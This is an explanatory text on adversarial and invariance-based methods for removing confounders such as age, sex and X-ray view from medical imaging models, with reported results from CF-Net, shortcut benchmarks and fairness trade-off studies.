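Zheng and colleagues hid age and sex so that a cancer model would treat groups more equally. Other imaging researchers hide the same variables because a network can treat them as signs of disease. They call the hidden variable a confounder, meaning that it is linked to both the image X and the diagnosis Y. Their papers usually have no treatment variable, so they rarely mean a variable that influences both a treatment and an outcome.

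Age is the standard example in brain scans. Brains change visibly with age, and many brain diseases are more common in older people. If the patients in a dataset are older than the healthy volunteers, a network can classify many scans correctly just by recognising old brains. It will then miss the disease in young patients. A can also stand for a confounder of this kind, although some confounders, such as the angle of an X-ray, are not characteristics of the patient.

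In *AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish confounding from what AI researchers call bias. Bias comes from unrepresentative training data, and researchers usually test their remedies on data without that bias. A confounder such as age exists in the real world, so it is also present in the test data. The aim is then to find out whether the image still predicts the diagnosis once the confounder's influence is removed.

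### Three networks and a subgroup

*Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) introduced CF-Net (confounder-free neural network). The network's first task was to recognise HIV infection from brain MRI scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy controls. Age was the confounder, because the patients' average age was 51 and the controls' was 45.

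CF-Net plays the same adversarial game as LAFTR, with three networks:

- The feature extractor, which is the encoder, turns a scan into a representation Z of 4,096 numbers.
- The predictor estimates the diagnosis Y from Z.
- The adversary estimates age, A, from Z. Its estimate is Â.

The encoder and the predictor minimise

L = L_P + λ·corr²(A, Â)

where L_P is the error in predicting the diagnosis and corr² is the squared correlation between true and estimated age. The adversary maximises corr². Zhao and colleagues set λ to 1. Each round of training has three steps:

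1. The encoder and predictor take a small step that lowers L_P on a batch of scans from the whole training set.
2. The encoder stays fixed while the adversary takes a step that raises corr² on a batch of controls only.
3. The adversary stays fixed while the encoder takes a step that lowers corr² on a batch of controls only.

Training the adversary only on controls lets the encoder hide age without hiding the diagnosis. The patients were older than the controls, so the diagnosis gives some information about age, and an encoder that had to hide age completely across the whole dataset would also have to hide the diagnosis. Controls all have the same diagnosis, so the adversary can estimate their age only from other information in the scan. Zhao and colleagues chose controls over patients because HIV speeds up brain ageing and they wanted the adversary to learn normal ageing.

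They describe the result as a representation that is independent of age given the diagnosis (class-conditional invariance), but training enforces this only for controls. LAFTR's adversary for equalized odds compares groups within each outcome, whereas CF-Net's objective does not prevent Z from encoding the age of the HIV patients.

The method also needs the groups to overlap, which is the imaging counterpart of positivity. Zhao and colleagues point out that if every patient were older than every control, no method could reliably separate ageing from disease using the data alone.

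### Why the adversary's score is a correlation

The correlation score comes from BR-Net, an earlier method by the same group (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2019, *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*). Cross-entropy works for categories, so using it for age would mean dividing people into age bands. Squared error handles continuous variables, but the encoder can easily increase it without removing the information about age.

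Suppose three people are 30, 50 and 70 years old and the adversary estimates all three ages correctly. The encoder then changes Z so that the estimates become 130, 150 and 170. The average squared error rises from 0 to 10,000, so the encoder appears to have succeeded, but Z still contains everyone's age, and a new adversary could recover it by subtracting 100. Squared error has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep increasing it this way without removing any information about age. Shifting the estimates doesn't help the encoder if the objective is correlation, because the correlation between true and estimated age is 1 both before and after the shift. An adversary that adapted instantly would subtract the 100 itself, but in practice the two sides take turns training and the adversary adapts too slowly to prevent the problem.

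Adeli and colleagues prove that if even the best possible adversary can find no function of Z correlated with A, then the average of A is the same at every value of Z. This is a stronger result than zero correlation usually gives, which is only that there is no straight-line relationship. One function of Z is φ(Z) = E[A | Z], the average age of people with representation Z. Its covariance with A equals its own variance, so the covariance is zero only if φ is constant.

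This property, called mean independence, is weaker than full independence. It allows one value of Z to belong only to 50-year-olds and another to equal numbers of 30- and 70-year-olds, because the average age is 50 for both. A classifier using Z could then predict disease for all the 30- and 70-year-olds and health for all the 50-year-olds. Adeli and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no prediction from Z must be fully independent of the attribute, but this example shows that the conclusion does not follow for a continuous attribute.

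They did measure the remaining dependence with distance correlation, which is zero only when two variables are independent. The table shows their results on the HIV scans. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients and the share of controls that a model classifies correctly.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Remaining dependence on age (squared distance correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
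| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 0.808 | 0.21 |
| Network that also predicts age | 74.2% | 0.825 | 0.47 |
| Squared-error adversary | 64.8% | 0.752 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on the correlation between prediction and age | 73.2% | 0.808 | 0.15 |
| BR-Net | 74.2% | 0.809 | 0.05 |

The squared-error adversary reduced accuracy without hiding age at all, which supports the argument for using correlation instead. BR-Net removed most of the dependence on age, but it had the same AUROC as ordinary training, so it ranked people no better. It classified more of them correctly at the standard cut-off because the ordinary network labelled too many patients as controls. Changing the ordinary network's cut-off might have achieved some of the same gain.

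### Brain scans and hand X-rays

CF-Net had a balanced accuracy of 74.1% on the HIV scans, against 71.6% for ordinary training, a difference that chance could explain. The benefit is clearer in a subset of 122 patients and 122 controls with matching ages, where age doesn't help predict the diagnosis. Ordinary training fell to 68.4% there, while CF-Net stayed at 74.2%. The ordinary network identified only 36% of the younger HIV patients, and CF-Net identified 63%.

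Unlike many of the fairness studies on patient records, Zhao and colleagues also probed the finished representation. They trained a new network, with the same design as the adversary, to estimate the age of controls from it. In held-out controls, the correlation between estimated and true age was 0.95 with ordinary training. With CF-Net it was 0.12, which was not significantly different from zero.

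Their second task was to identify the sex of 674 adolescents from brain scans. The girls were further into puberty than boys of the same age, so the confounder was a score for pubertal development. Here the researchers could compare different subgroups for the adversary. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Training | Everyone | Matched for puberty | Early puberty | Later puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
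| Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Adversary on everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| Adversary on girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Adversary on boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Hiding puberty across the whole dataset made the network worse everywhere, as expected from the conflict between the two aims. Restricting the adversary to girls helped little because few girls had low scores, so the adversary could not learn what early puberty looks like, whereas boys' scores covered the full range. The method could therefore help or harm depending on the subgroup, and someone without a matched test set could easily choose the wrong one. The best version still scored slightly below ordinary training on the full dataset, where the confounder is a useful clue.

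The third task was to estimate bone age from hand X-rays of 12,611 children. The boys were on average 16 months older than the girls, and an ordinary network overestimated girls' ages compared with boys'. Bone age is continuous, so the researchers could not train the adversary on a group with one diagnosis. Instead, they gave it 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls from each ten-month interval between 75 and 175 months, sampling some children more than once. The average error on 3,153 held-out children fell from 13.8 months to 11.2. When the adversary received all the children without this matching, the error was about the same as with ordinary training.

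### What other groups found with CF-Net

Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023) independently tested CF-Net in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, using brain scans from UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. In one experiment, a network had to identify a person's sex after training on data with few people over 55. CF-Net improved results for the worst-served age group about as much as a method that concentrates training on whichever group has the largest error. The improvement was marginal when people over 55 made up only 1% of the training data (52 scans).

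In another experiment, the network had to recognise people with a large volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots on MRI that become more common with age. CF-Net helped when older people were moderately under-represented, but not when younger people were. Pombo and colleagues were proposing their own method, which generates synthetic scans of the under-represented group, and it did better than CF-Net in all these comparisons. Their results are still consistent with the need for overlap, since an adversary cannot learn to recognise a group that is nearly absent.

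Removing a confounder that is correlated with the target also limits how well any training method can predict the target. Liu and colleagues generated images of circles in which larger circles were darker, with a correlation of −0.668 between size and brightness. The task was to predict brightness without using size. An estimate uncorrelated with size can have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.668²) = 0.744 with brightness. Without correction, their network reached 0.992. CF-Net reached 0.732 and their own method 0.743, both close to the limit.

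Their method keeps the confounder in Z and looks for a direction within Z that varies with the target but not with the confounder. They avoid adversarial training, which they too describe as unstable. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) argues that complete invariance to age is often undesirable, because age also carries clinically meaningful information. Its method removes only the dominant trend with age.

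### The angle of a chest X-ray

A confounder matters most when its link to the disease changes from one hospital to another. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, tested whether an adversary could protect a model against such a change. They trained the model on frontal X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, which contains 191,229 of them, and tested it on held-out CheXpert X-rays and on MIMIC, a collection from a different hospital system.

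The confounder was the view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. They usually enter through the back, but a portable machine at the bedside sends them through the front. The sickest patients need portable machines, so disease is normally more common in front-entry images. In the Stanford data, however, pneumonia was less common in front-entry images (2.1%) than in back-entry ones (3.9%). A network that learned this pattern would be less accurate on data with the usual pattern.

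A network recognised the view in held-out images with an AUROC of 1.0. To test whether the pneumonia model used the view, Janizek and colleagues trained another network to predict it from the pneumonia score alone. This network did much better than chance. The same test found no sign that the model used sex, as expected, since 2.4% of both men and women had pneumonia.

They then turned this test into an adversary. It received only the pneumonia score, and it trained on the whole dataset before each update to the pneumonia model, which kept it close to its best performance. Afterwards, a network could no longer predict the view from the score better than chance. The table compares the model's AUROC for pneumonia with that of four alternatives, averaged over three training runs.

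| Method | Stanford | Other hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input, set to its average in testing | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting images to equalise pneumonia rates | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Sampling images to equalise pneumonia rates | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversary lowered performance at Stanford and raised it elsewhere. Janizek and colleagues expected the drop because the view is an indirect effect of the disease, not a common cause of the disease and the image. Pneumonia causes symptoms, the symptoms influence which department treats the patient, and the department's machine determines the view. The view therefore helps predict pneumonia at Stanford, and hiding it discards that information. Deleting images to equalise the rates removed 35% of the training set, which may explain that method's poor result.

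MIMIC did not include view labels, so the researchers could not check directly that the link between view and pneumonia differed there. Their indirect evidence comes from artificial training sets of 20,000 images. The AUROC on MIMIC fell from 0.651 to 0.575 as the ratio between the pneumonia rates of the two views rose from 1:1 to 100:1. Hiding age instead of view did not help (0.695 against 0.703), as the researchers expected, because they did not think the link between age and pneumonia would differ much between hospitals. The adversary therefore helps only when the user already knows which link is likely to change.

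A plot of the network's last layer still showed the two views as separate groups, so the method removed information about the view from the score but not from the representation. This is the usual limitation of an adversary that receives only the network's output.

### The 2026 benchmark

Researchers now often describe a model that relies on such clues as using a shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten ways of training against known shortcuts. They used three datasets:

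- Handwritten digits, where the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the shortcut was the thickness of the strokes.
- Chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex.
- Retinal scans, where the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial noise pattern.

They selected the training images so that the shortcut gave the right answer 95% of the time. In the X-ray data, for example, 95% of the images showed a man with fluid or a woman without it. They then tested the models on images in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer 95% of the time.

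Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations during training until they are as common as the others. The adversary, designed by Ganin and colleagues, tries to predict the shortcut variable from Z. Disentanglement divides Z into two parts, one for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalises statistical dependence between them. The benchmark included three measures of dependence: distance correlation, mutual information (estimated by an extra network) and maximum mean discrepancy.

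The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs on the reversed test images. The last column shows how often a simple probe recovered the patient's sex from the part of Z used for diagnosis, where chance is 50%.

| Method | Digits | Fluid | Drusen | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
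| Adversary + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

Distance correlation with rebalancing was the most consistent method across the datasets. Mutual information did almost as well but took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and 19 for the adversary. The adversary ranked in the middle. It beat ordinary training on every dataset, but on the chest X-rays it did much worse than rebalancing, which is simpler and took only 2 minutes. Its small lead over rebalancing on the retinal scans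 is within the variation between training runs.

The benchmark's adversary performed poorly partly because it was trained to hide sex across all the images. When sex matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, hiding sex largely hides the diagnosis too. CF-Net avoids this conflict by limiting its adversary to images with one diagnosis. Rebalancing also removes the conflict, and it raised the adversary's AUROC on the chest X-rays from 0.64 to 0.72. But rebalancing alone reached 0.84, so adding the adversary made the model worse. The benchmark did not include CF-Net or any other adversary limited to one diagnosis.

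In the pneumonia study the ranking was reversed, with the adversary first and resampling last, but the conditions were very different. Pneumonia was rare and only about twice as common in one view as in the other, while the benchmark had two equally common classes and a nearly perfect shortcut. Müller and Berens found that the methods gained little when the shortcut was weaker, and on the digits none helped substantially until the shortcut was right more than 85% of the time. They defend the 95% setting by citing a public COVID-19 collection in which almost all the positive X-rays came from a single source.

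### A dementia model trained on hospital scans

In *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, Leming and Im (2025) combined several of these techniques in a model that takes up to 14 brain images per patient and estimates the probability of several types of dementia. They trained it on 183,018 images from 11,015 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on 125,493 images from 6,662 patients at another Boston hospital and many outside sites.

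Routine scans contain clues that have nothing to do with the brain. Doctors often order PET scans at memory clinics, so having one suggests a memory problem. Leming and Im used an adversary to mask sex, age, site and imaging modality (MRI, CT or PET). The encoder learned to represent every image like the most common type, so a PET scan's representation resembled an MRI scan's. Leming and Im also matched patients by age within each training batch and added a loss term that pushed apart images with the same confounder. The classifier then received the patient's age as a number, so it could use age directly and would gain little by inferring it from the scan.

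On the outside data, AUROC ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease, a rare dementia, to 0.94 for mild cognitive impairment. These figures exclude images that the model set aside as too different from its training data. To measure how much the images contributed, Leming and Im trained a separate model on age, sex, ethnicity and technical details of the scan. The images raised AUROC by 0.275 for Lewy body dementia, 0.221 for Pick's disease and 0.154 for vascular dementia.

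The two largest gains rest on only 26 and 9 test patients. Mild cognitive impairment had the best AUROC, but Leming and Im do not highlight a gain for it. Patients with mild cognitive impairment had an average age of 72, compared with 42 for the patients without dementia, so age alone separates the two groups well. The main results also do not show how much the adversary contributed beyond the age matching and the other measures. The adversary probably did some harm, as the model did much worse with CT or PET images alone than with MRI. Leming and Im think the adversary discouraged the model from using CT and PET images because their presence was so closely tied to disease.

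Medical care also affected the labels. The general dementia label included anyone who had ever been prescribed a memory drug, so a doctor's treatment decision could cause a patient to be labeled as having dementia. Among patients whose records stated whether they were Hispanic, 6.2% of those with dementia and 11.4% of those without it were Hispanic. Other studies have found that dementia is more common in Hispanic people, and Leming and Im suspect that the difference in their data reflects who seeks treatment. Masking age, sex and modality in the images does not remove that difference.

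## What hiding group membership costs in accuracy, error rates and calibration

Hiding the view from the pneumonia model lowered its AUROC at Stanford, because the view helped to predict the disease there. A patient's group can also be predictive. If a disease is more common in men than in women, a representation that hides sex loses information that helps to predict the disease. The loss depends mainly on how much the groups' base rates differ and on exactly what the representation has to hide.

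### What each kind of invariance guarantees

If the representation Z has the same distribution in every group (marginal invariance), so does any prediction computed from Z alone, which is demographic parity. If Z has the same distribution in every group among sick patients, and also among healthy patients (class-conditional invariance), those predictions satisfy equalized odds. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) sets out both implications and tests their consequences.

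A representation can rarely have both properties. Write πₐ for the base rate in group a. The distribution of Z in that group is a mixture of its sick and healthy patients:

P(Z=z | A=a) = πₐ P(Z=z | Y=1, A=a) + (1 − πₐ) P(Z=z | Y=0, A=a)

Class-conditional invariance makes the two probabilities on the right the same in every group, but the weights πₐ and 1 − πₐ still differ. If Z carries any information about the disease, its overall distribution therefore differs between groups with different base rates. In the earlier example with the values "high" and "low", the disease affected 75% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1, and Z was "high" for 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. So a probe can recover some information about the group even when the representation satisfies class-conditional invariance.

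Class-conditional invariance also holds when base rates change, provided the disease looks the same as before, because only the weights on the two class distributions change, whereas marginal invariance is lost because it depends on a balance between those weights and the distributions. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data where the rates were far apart. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal invariance, while the equalized odds gap went from 0.05 to 0.03 with class-conditional invariance. Base rates vary between hospitals, so this difference matters when a model is used outside the hospital where it was trained.

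Class-conditional invariance has a drawback when sick patients in one group are sicker than those in the other. Suppose doctors diagnose group 1 later, so its recorded cases are more severe. The encoder must still give the sick patients of both groups the same distribution of Z, so it must represent some severe cases in group 1 like milder cases in group 0. A doctor who used Z to judge urgency would underestimate how ill those patients are.

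### The least error that demographic parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity sets a minimum on a model's errors whenever base rates differ between groups. For the proof, let qₐ be the share of group a that the model predicts positive, and eₐ the share it predicts wrongly.

1. In each group, eₐ ≥ |πₐ − qₐ|. Correct predictions add equally to the share of positive outcomes and the share of positive predictions, so only errors can make the two shares differ. If 88% of a group recover and the model predicts recovery for 70%, it is wrong about at least 18%.
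2. Demographic parity means that q₀ and q₁ are the same number, q.
3. Adding the two inequalities gives e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − q| + |q − π₁|. The distance from π₀ to π₁ by way of q cannot be shorter than the direct distance, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

In the two-group hospital example, 88% of group 0 and 52% of group 1 recovered. The two error rates of any model that satisfies parity therefore sum to at least 0.36, and at least one group has an error rate of 18% or more. This holds even for a model that knows every patient's outcome in advance. Such a model could only choose where the errors fall:

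| Share predicted to recover, in both groups | Lowest possible error in group 0 | Lowest possible error in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0% | 36% |
| 70% | 18% | 18% |
| 52% | 36% | 0% |

In the top row, the model predicts recovery for 36% of the patients in group 1 who will not recover. In the bottom row, it fails to predict recovery for 36% of the patients in group 0 who will recover.

The sum counts both groups equally, whatever their size. If group 1 made up only 5% of the patients, the model in the top row would be wrong for 1.8% of all patients, and a hospital that checked only overall accuracy would hardly notice.

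If the only information available in the hospital example is each patient's group and treatment, the most accurate predictions are wrong for 12% of group 0 and 48% of group 1, so the two error rates sum to 0.60. Predicting recovery for everyone gives the same error rates and satisfies parity, so parity doesn't reduce accuracy there. Parity does reduce accuracy once a model has enough information to push the sum below the minimum that parity allows.

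Adversarial training reaches parity only approximately, which lowers the minimum for e₀ + e₁. If the parity gap is δ, the same steps give e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − δ. In the hospital example, allowing a gap of 10 percentage points reduces the minimum from 0.36 to 0.26. Parikh and colleagues compared 2,040 evaluations of their models with this bound, and none fell below it.

Equalized odds sets no such minimum on error, because a perfect model satisfies it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also considers accuracy parity, which means equal overall error rates across groups and which a perfect model also satisfies. Zhao and Gordon found that a representation that hides group membership brings the two groups' error rates close together if the best rule for predicting the outcome is nearly the same in both groups.

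### Why calibration suffers

Marginal invariance gives both groups the same average score, so, like the earlier model that gave every patient a 70% chance of recovery, it can't match both groups' base rates when they differ. Changing the average moves error from one group to the other, but the two errors always differ by the gap in base rates, which is 36 points in that example.

With class-conditional invariance, a value of Z still means different things in different groups. In the "high" and "low" example, the chance of having the disease is as follows:

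| Value of Z | Group 0 | Group 1 | Both groups, if equally large |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Low | 25% | 6% | 12.5% |

A vendor who receives only Z can give patients with the value "low" only one score. The best score for the whole population is 12.5%, which is half the true risk in group 0 and twice the true risk in group 1. If a doctor ordered further tests for patients who scored above 20%, the sick patients in group 0 with the value "low" would not get them.

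A vendor who knew group membership could correct the score, but the representation is designed to hide it. Parikh and colleagues note that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates concerns scores, and that yes-or-no decisions based on a calibrated score can sometimes have equal error rates.

### When hiding the group can improve a model

Hiding a patient's group might still improve predictions if the model would otherwise misuse it. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, worked out when this is possible. They divide an image's features into those caused by the disease and those caused by the patient's group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features don't help predict the label once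 the disease features are known.

They then ask two things of a method that hides the group. It should be effective, meaning that it removes information about the group that ordinary training would have kept. It should also be harmless, meaning that it keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label in the test data. Their argument has three steps:

1. If the training data are unbiased, the group features do not help, so ordinary training ignores them and there is nothing to remove. An effective method therefore requires biased training data.
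2. If the test data are biased, the group features help to predict the label there, so removing them loses accuracy. A harmless method therefore requires unbiased test data.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they are either both biased or both unbiased, so no method can be effective and harmless.

Researchers usually create a test set by splitting one dataset at random, so it has the same distribution as the training set. On such a test, hiding the group either changes nothing or lowers performance. This fits the comparison across 25 clinical prediction problems, where fairness penalties mostly made the models worse. Hiding the group can improve performance only if the training data are biased and the model is then used on unbiased data, which is roughly what happened when the pneumonia model moved from Stanford to another hospital system.

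The argument assumes that ordinary training keeps only information that helps to predict the label. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if a network has too little data or has not trained for long enough. It also seems to fail in larger networks, because Parikh and colleagues found that all of their ordinary models encoded the group more strongly than accurate prediction required. A method can remove this excess group information without reducing accuracy.

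Jones and colleagues describe three ways in which a dataset can become biased. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a medical example of each:

- In a presentation disparity, the disease looks different in the two groups, for instance because referral rules mean that patients in one place have their scans at a later stage of illness.
- In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group, for instance because of unequal access to healthcare.
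- In an annotation disparity, the labels follow different rules, for instance because software extracts them less accurately from reports in one language than in another.

To test when hiding the group helps, Jones and colleagues paired five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs with sex, age, race or skin type, which gave 11 pairs of dataset and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each by taking half of the sick patients in one group and blurring their images (a presentation disparity), deleting them (a prevalence disparity) or relabelling them as healthy (an annotation disparity). They trained an ordinary model, an adversarial one and a class-conditional one on all four versions, with five random starting points each, for 660 training runs.

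When trained and tested on the original data, the adversarial model was about as accurate as the ordinary model, or less accurate, for both groups in all 11 pairs. When trained on biased data and tested on the original data, it helped mainly with presentation disparities, where it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group only if the attribute was easy to read from the image. It offered little benefit for the other two kinds of bias. The class-conditional method showed the same trends.

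Jones and Glocker report that a network recognised a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the dataset, but from a retinal photograph with only 0.64. In a separate experiment, they mislabelled a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy. When the AUROC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because a network that cannot recognise the group has to learn one rule for everybody, and the other group's correct labels outweigh the mistakes. A network that can recognise the group can learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

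An adversary is useful only if the model would otherwise apply a separate rule to each group. When group membership was hard to detect from the images, hiding it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that in such images the signs of group membership overlap with the signs of disease, so an encoder that removes one also damages the other.

These experiments added artificial bias to data that the researchers assumed was otherwise unbiased. Real datasets have their own biases, and blurring an image only crudely imitates late diagnosis. Jones and colleagues recognise that a realistic test needs an unbiased dataset, but that anyone who had one could train on it directly without hiding the group.

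### Measured costs on census data and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues measured the loss in performance from each kind of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the main results, they used fair normalizing flows instead of an adversary, because their adversaries had failed to hide group membership. These flows estimate the distribution of the data in each group and learn transformations that make the distributions match. To widen the difference in base rates, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate.

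The Dutch census data cover 60,420 people, with sex as the attribute and a high-level occupation as the outcome. After the removal, the base rates in the training data were 20% for women and 62% for men. On Adult, the outcome was again an income above $50,000. The two X-ray tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as the attribute. The table's probe column gives the best AUROC among several new probes at recovering sex from the representation. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average score is from the base rate.

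| Data and method | AUROC for the outcome | Probe for sex | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch census, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch census, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
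| Adult, class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cardiomegaly, marginal | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

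On the Dutch data, marginal invariance almost eliminated the parity gap but made the equalized odds gap six times as large and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. With the natural base rates of 33% and 62%, it still gave an AUROC of 0.71 and an equalized odds gap of 0.27, so the artificially wide difference in base rates was not the only cause. Class-conditional invariance kept AUROC at 0.89 and reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.03, but left most of the parity gap.

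Marginal invariance should produce a calibration gap equal to the difference in base rates, which was 0.42 on the Dutch training data and 0.25 on Adult. The measured gaps were close, at 0.44 and 0.23. The ordinary models did not receive the person's sex as an input. On Adult and the X-rays, where a probe recovered sex with an AUROC above 0.9, their calibration gap was 0.02 or less. On the Dutch data, where the probe reached only 0.77, the gap was 0.22. This suggests that the models needed to infer sex from other features to give calibrated scores for both sexes.

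The evidence for class-conditional invariance is weaker than the table suggests. On a fourth dataset, about crime in US communities, the method raised the equalized odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28, which Parikh and colleagues attribute to a group with fewer than 80 cases. The appendix to their paper also lists individual runs on Adult with equalized odds gaps between 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the main results. These gaps were larger than with ordinary training. In the same runs, a probe could still recover sex among people with the same outcome with an AUROC of about 0.8, so the method had evidently not achieved class-conditional invariance.

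The X-ray results are evidence against always rejecting methods that hide the group. Both kinds of invariance narrowed the equalized odds gap and lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. Base rates differed much less between groups than in the census data (21% of women and 31% of men had edema, and 9% and 16% had cardiomegaly), so the minimum error under parity was low. The ordinary networks also recognised sex almost perfectly, far better than these differences in base rates justify, so they probably held surplus information about sex that could be removed.

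Marginal alignment made the edema model less well calibrated. It overestimated women's risk by 7 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3, while the ordinary model was off by about 1 point or less for either sex. A hospital that uses the score only to sort X-rays into a queue might accept these errors, but they would mislead a doctor who reads the score as a patient's risk.

### Adversaries that fail to remove the attribute

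None of the representations in the table hid sex completely, and the adversarial ones hid it much less well than the others. Parikh and colleagues trained two adversarial models on the X-rays, one for each kind of invariance, with eight adversary strengths and five random starting points. New probes still recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Yet the equalized odds gap for edema was only 0.033 with the marginal adversary, so a small gap in error rates is poor evidence that a representation hides the group.

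In a smaller study of 51 configurations on the edema task, Parikh and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes recovered information that linear ones missed. With one method, linear probes performed close to chance, but a nonlinear probe still reached an AUROC of at least 0.83.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues had found the same problem in LAFTR in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They trained about 3,000 models on the Adult dataset and on images of digits with coloured backgrounds, where the colour served as the sensitive attribute. The fairness methods usually gave fairer predictions than ordinary networks, but their representations often revealed more about the attribute. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the predictions were fairer because these methods balance the groups in the training objective, not because they hide the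 attribute.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a new classifier recovered attributes after adversarial training, although a stronger adversary usually made this harder. It attributes the recovery to the adversary's limited size and to a correlation between the attribute and the outcome.

A more basic obstacle may be that some networks cannot remove information at all. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) prove this in *10 Years of Fair Representations* for networks that contain no randomness and in which every layer turns different inputs into different outputs. Patients with different records then always have different representations. Such an encoder can make the attribute harder to find, but in principle someone could still work backwards from the representation to the patient's record and read off whatever it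 reveals about the group.

The theorem applies to networks whose activation function (the simple operation that follows each layer's weighted sums) is one-to-one, such as the sigmoid. It does not apply to the widely used ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so merges different inputs. It also assumes that different patients produce different weighted sums. This assumption fails if an encoder gives a feature no weight anywhere, because patients who differ only in that feature then get the same representation. Computers also round numbers, which can merge patients whose representations are nearly equal. The theorem is best read as a warning that success in hiding group membership may depend on such details.

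Cerrato and colleagues tested the warning with 225,000 model fits, covering eight methods and six datasets. They then used another 110,000 fits to try to predict the sensitive attribute from the finished representations, with software that automatically searches for the best classifier. They concluded that methods without randomness or deliberate rounding have serious trouble removing sensitive information, though they can look fair at first.

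Adversarial training is also hard to control. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared adversaries with penalties for unfair predictions in 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. Raising the strength setting reliably traded accuracy for fairness with most methods, but not with adversarial training, even though Han and colleagues had used a technique to stabilise it. A penalty on the statistical dependence between the prediction and the attribute gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Reddy and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested gave different results with different random starting points, but that LAFTR varied less than the others.

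### Equality through worse results

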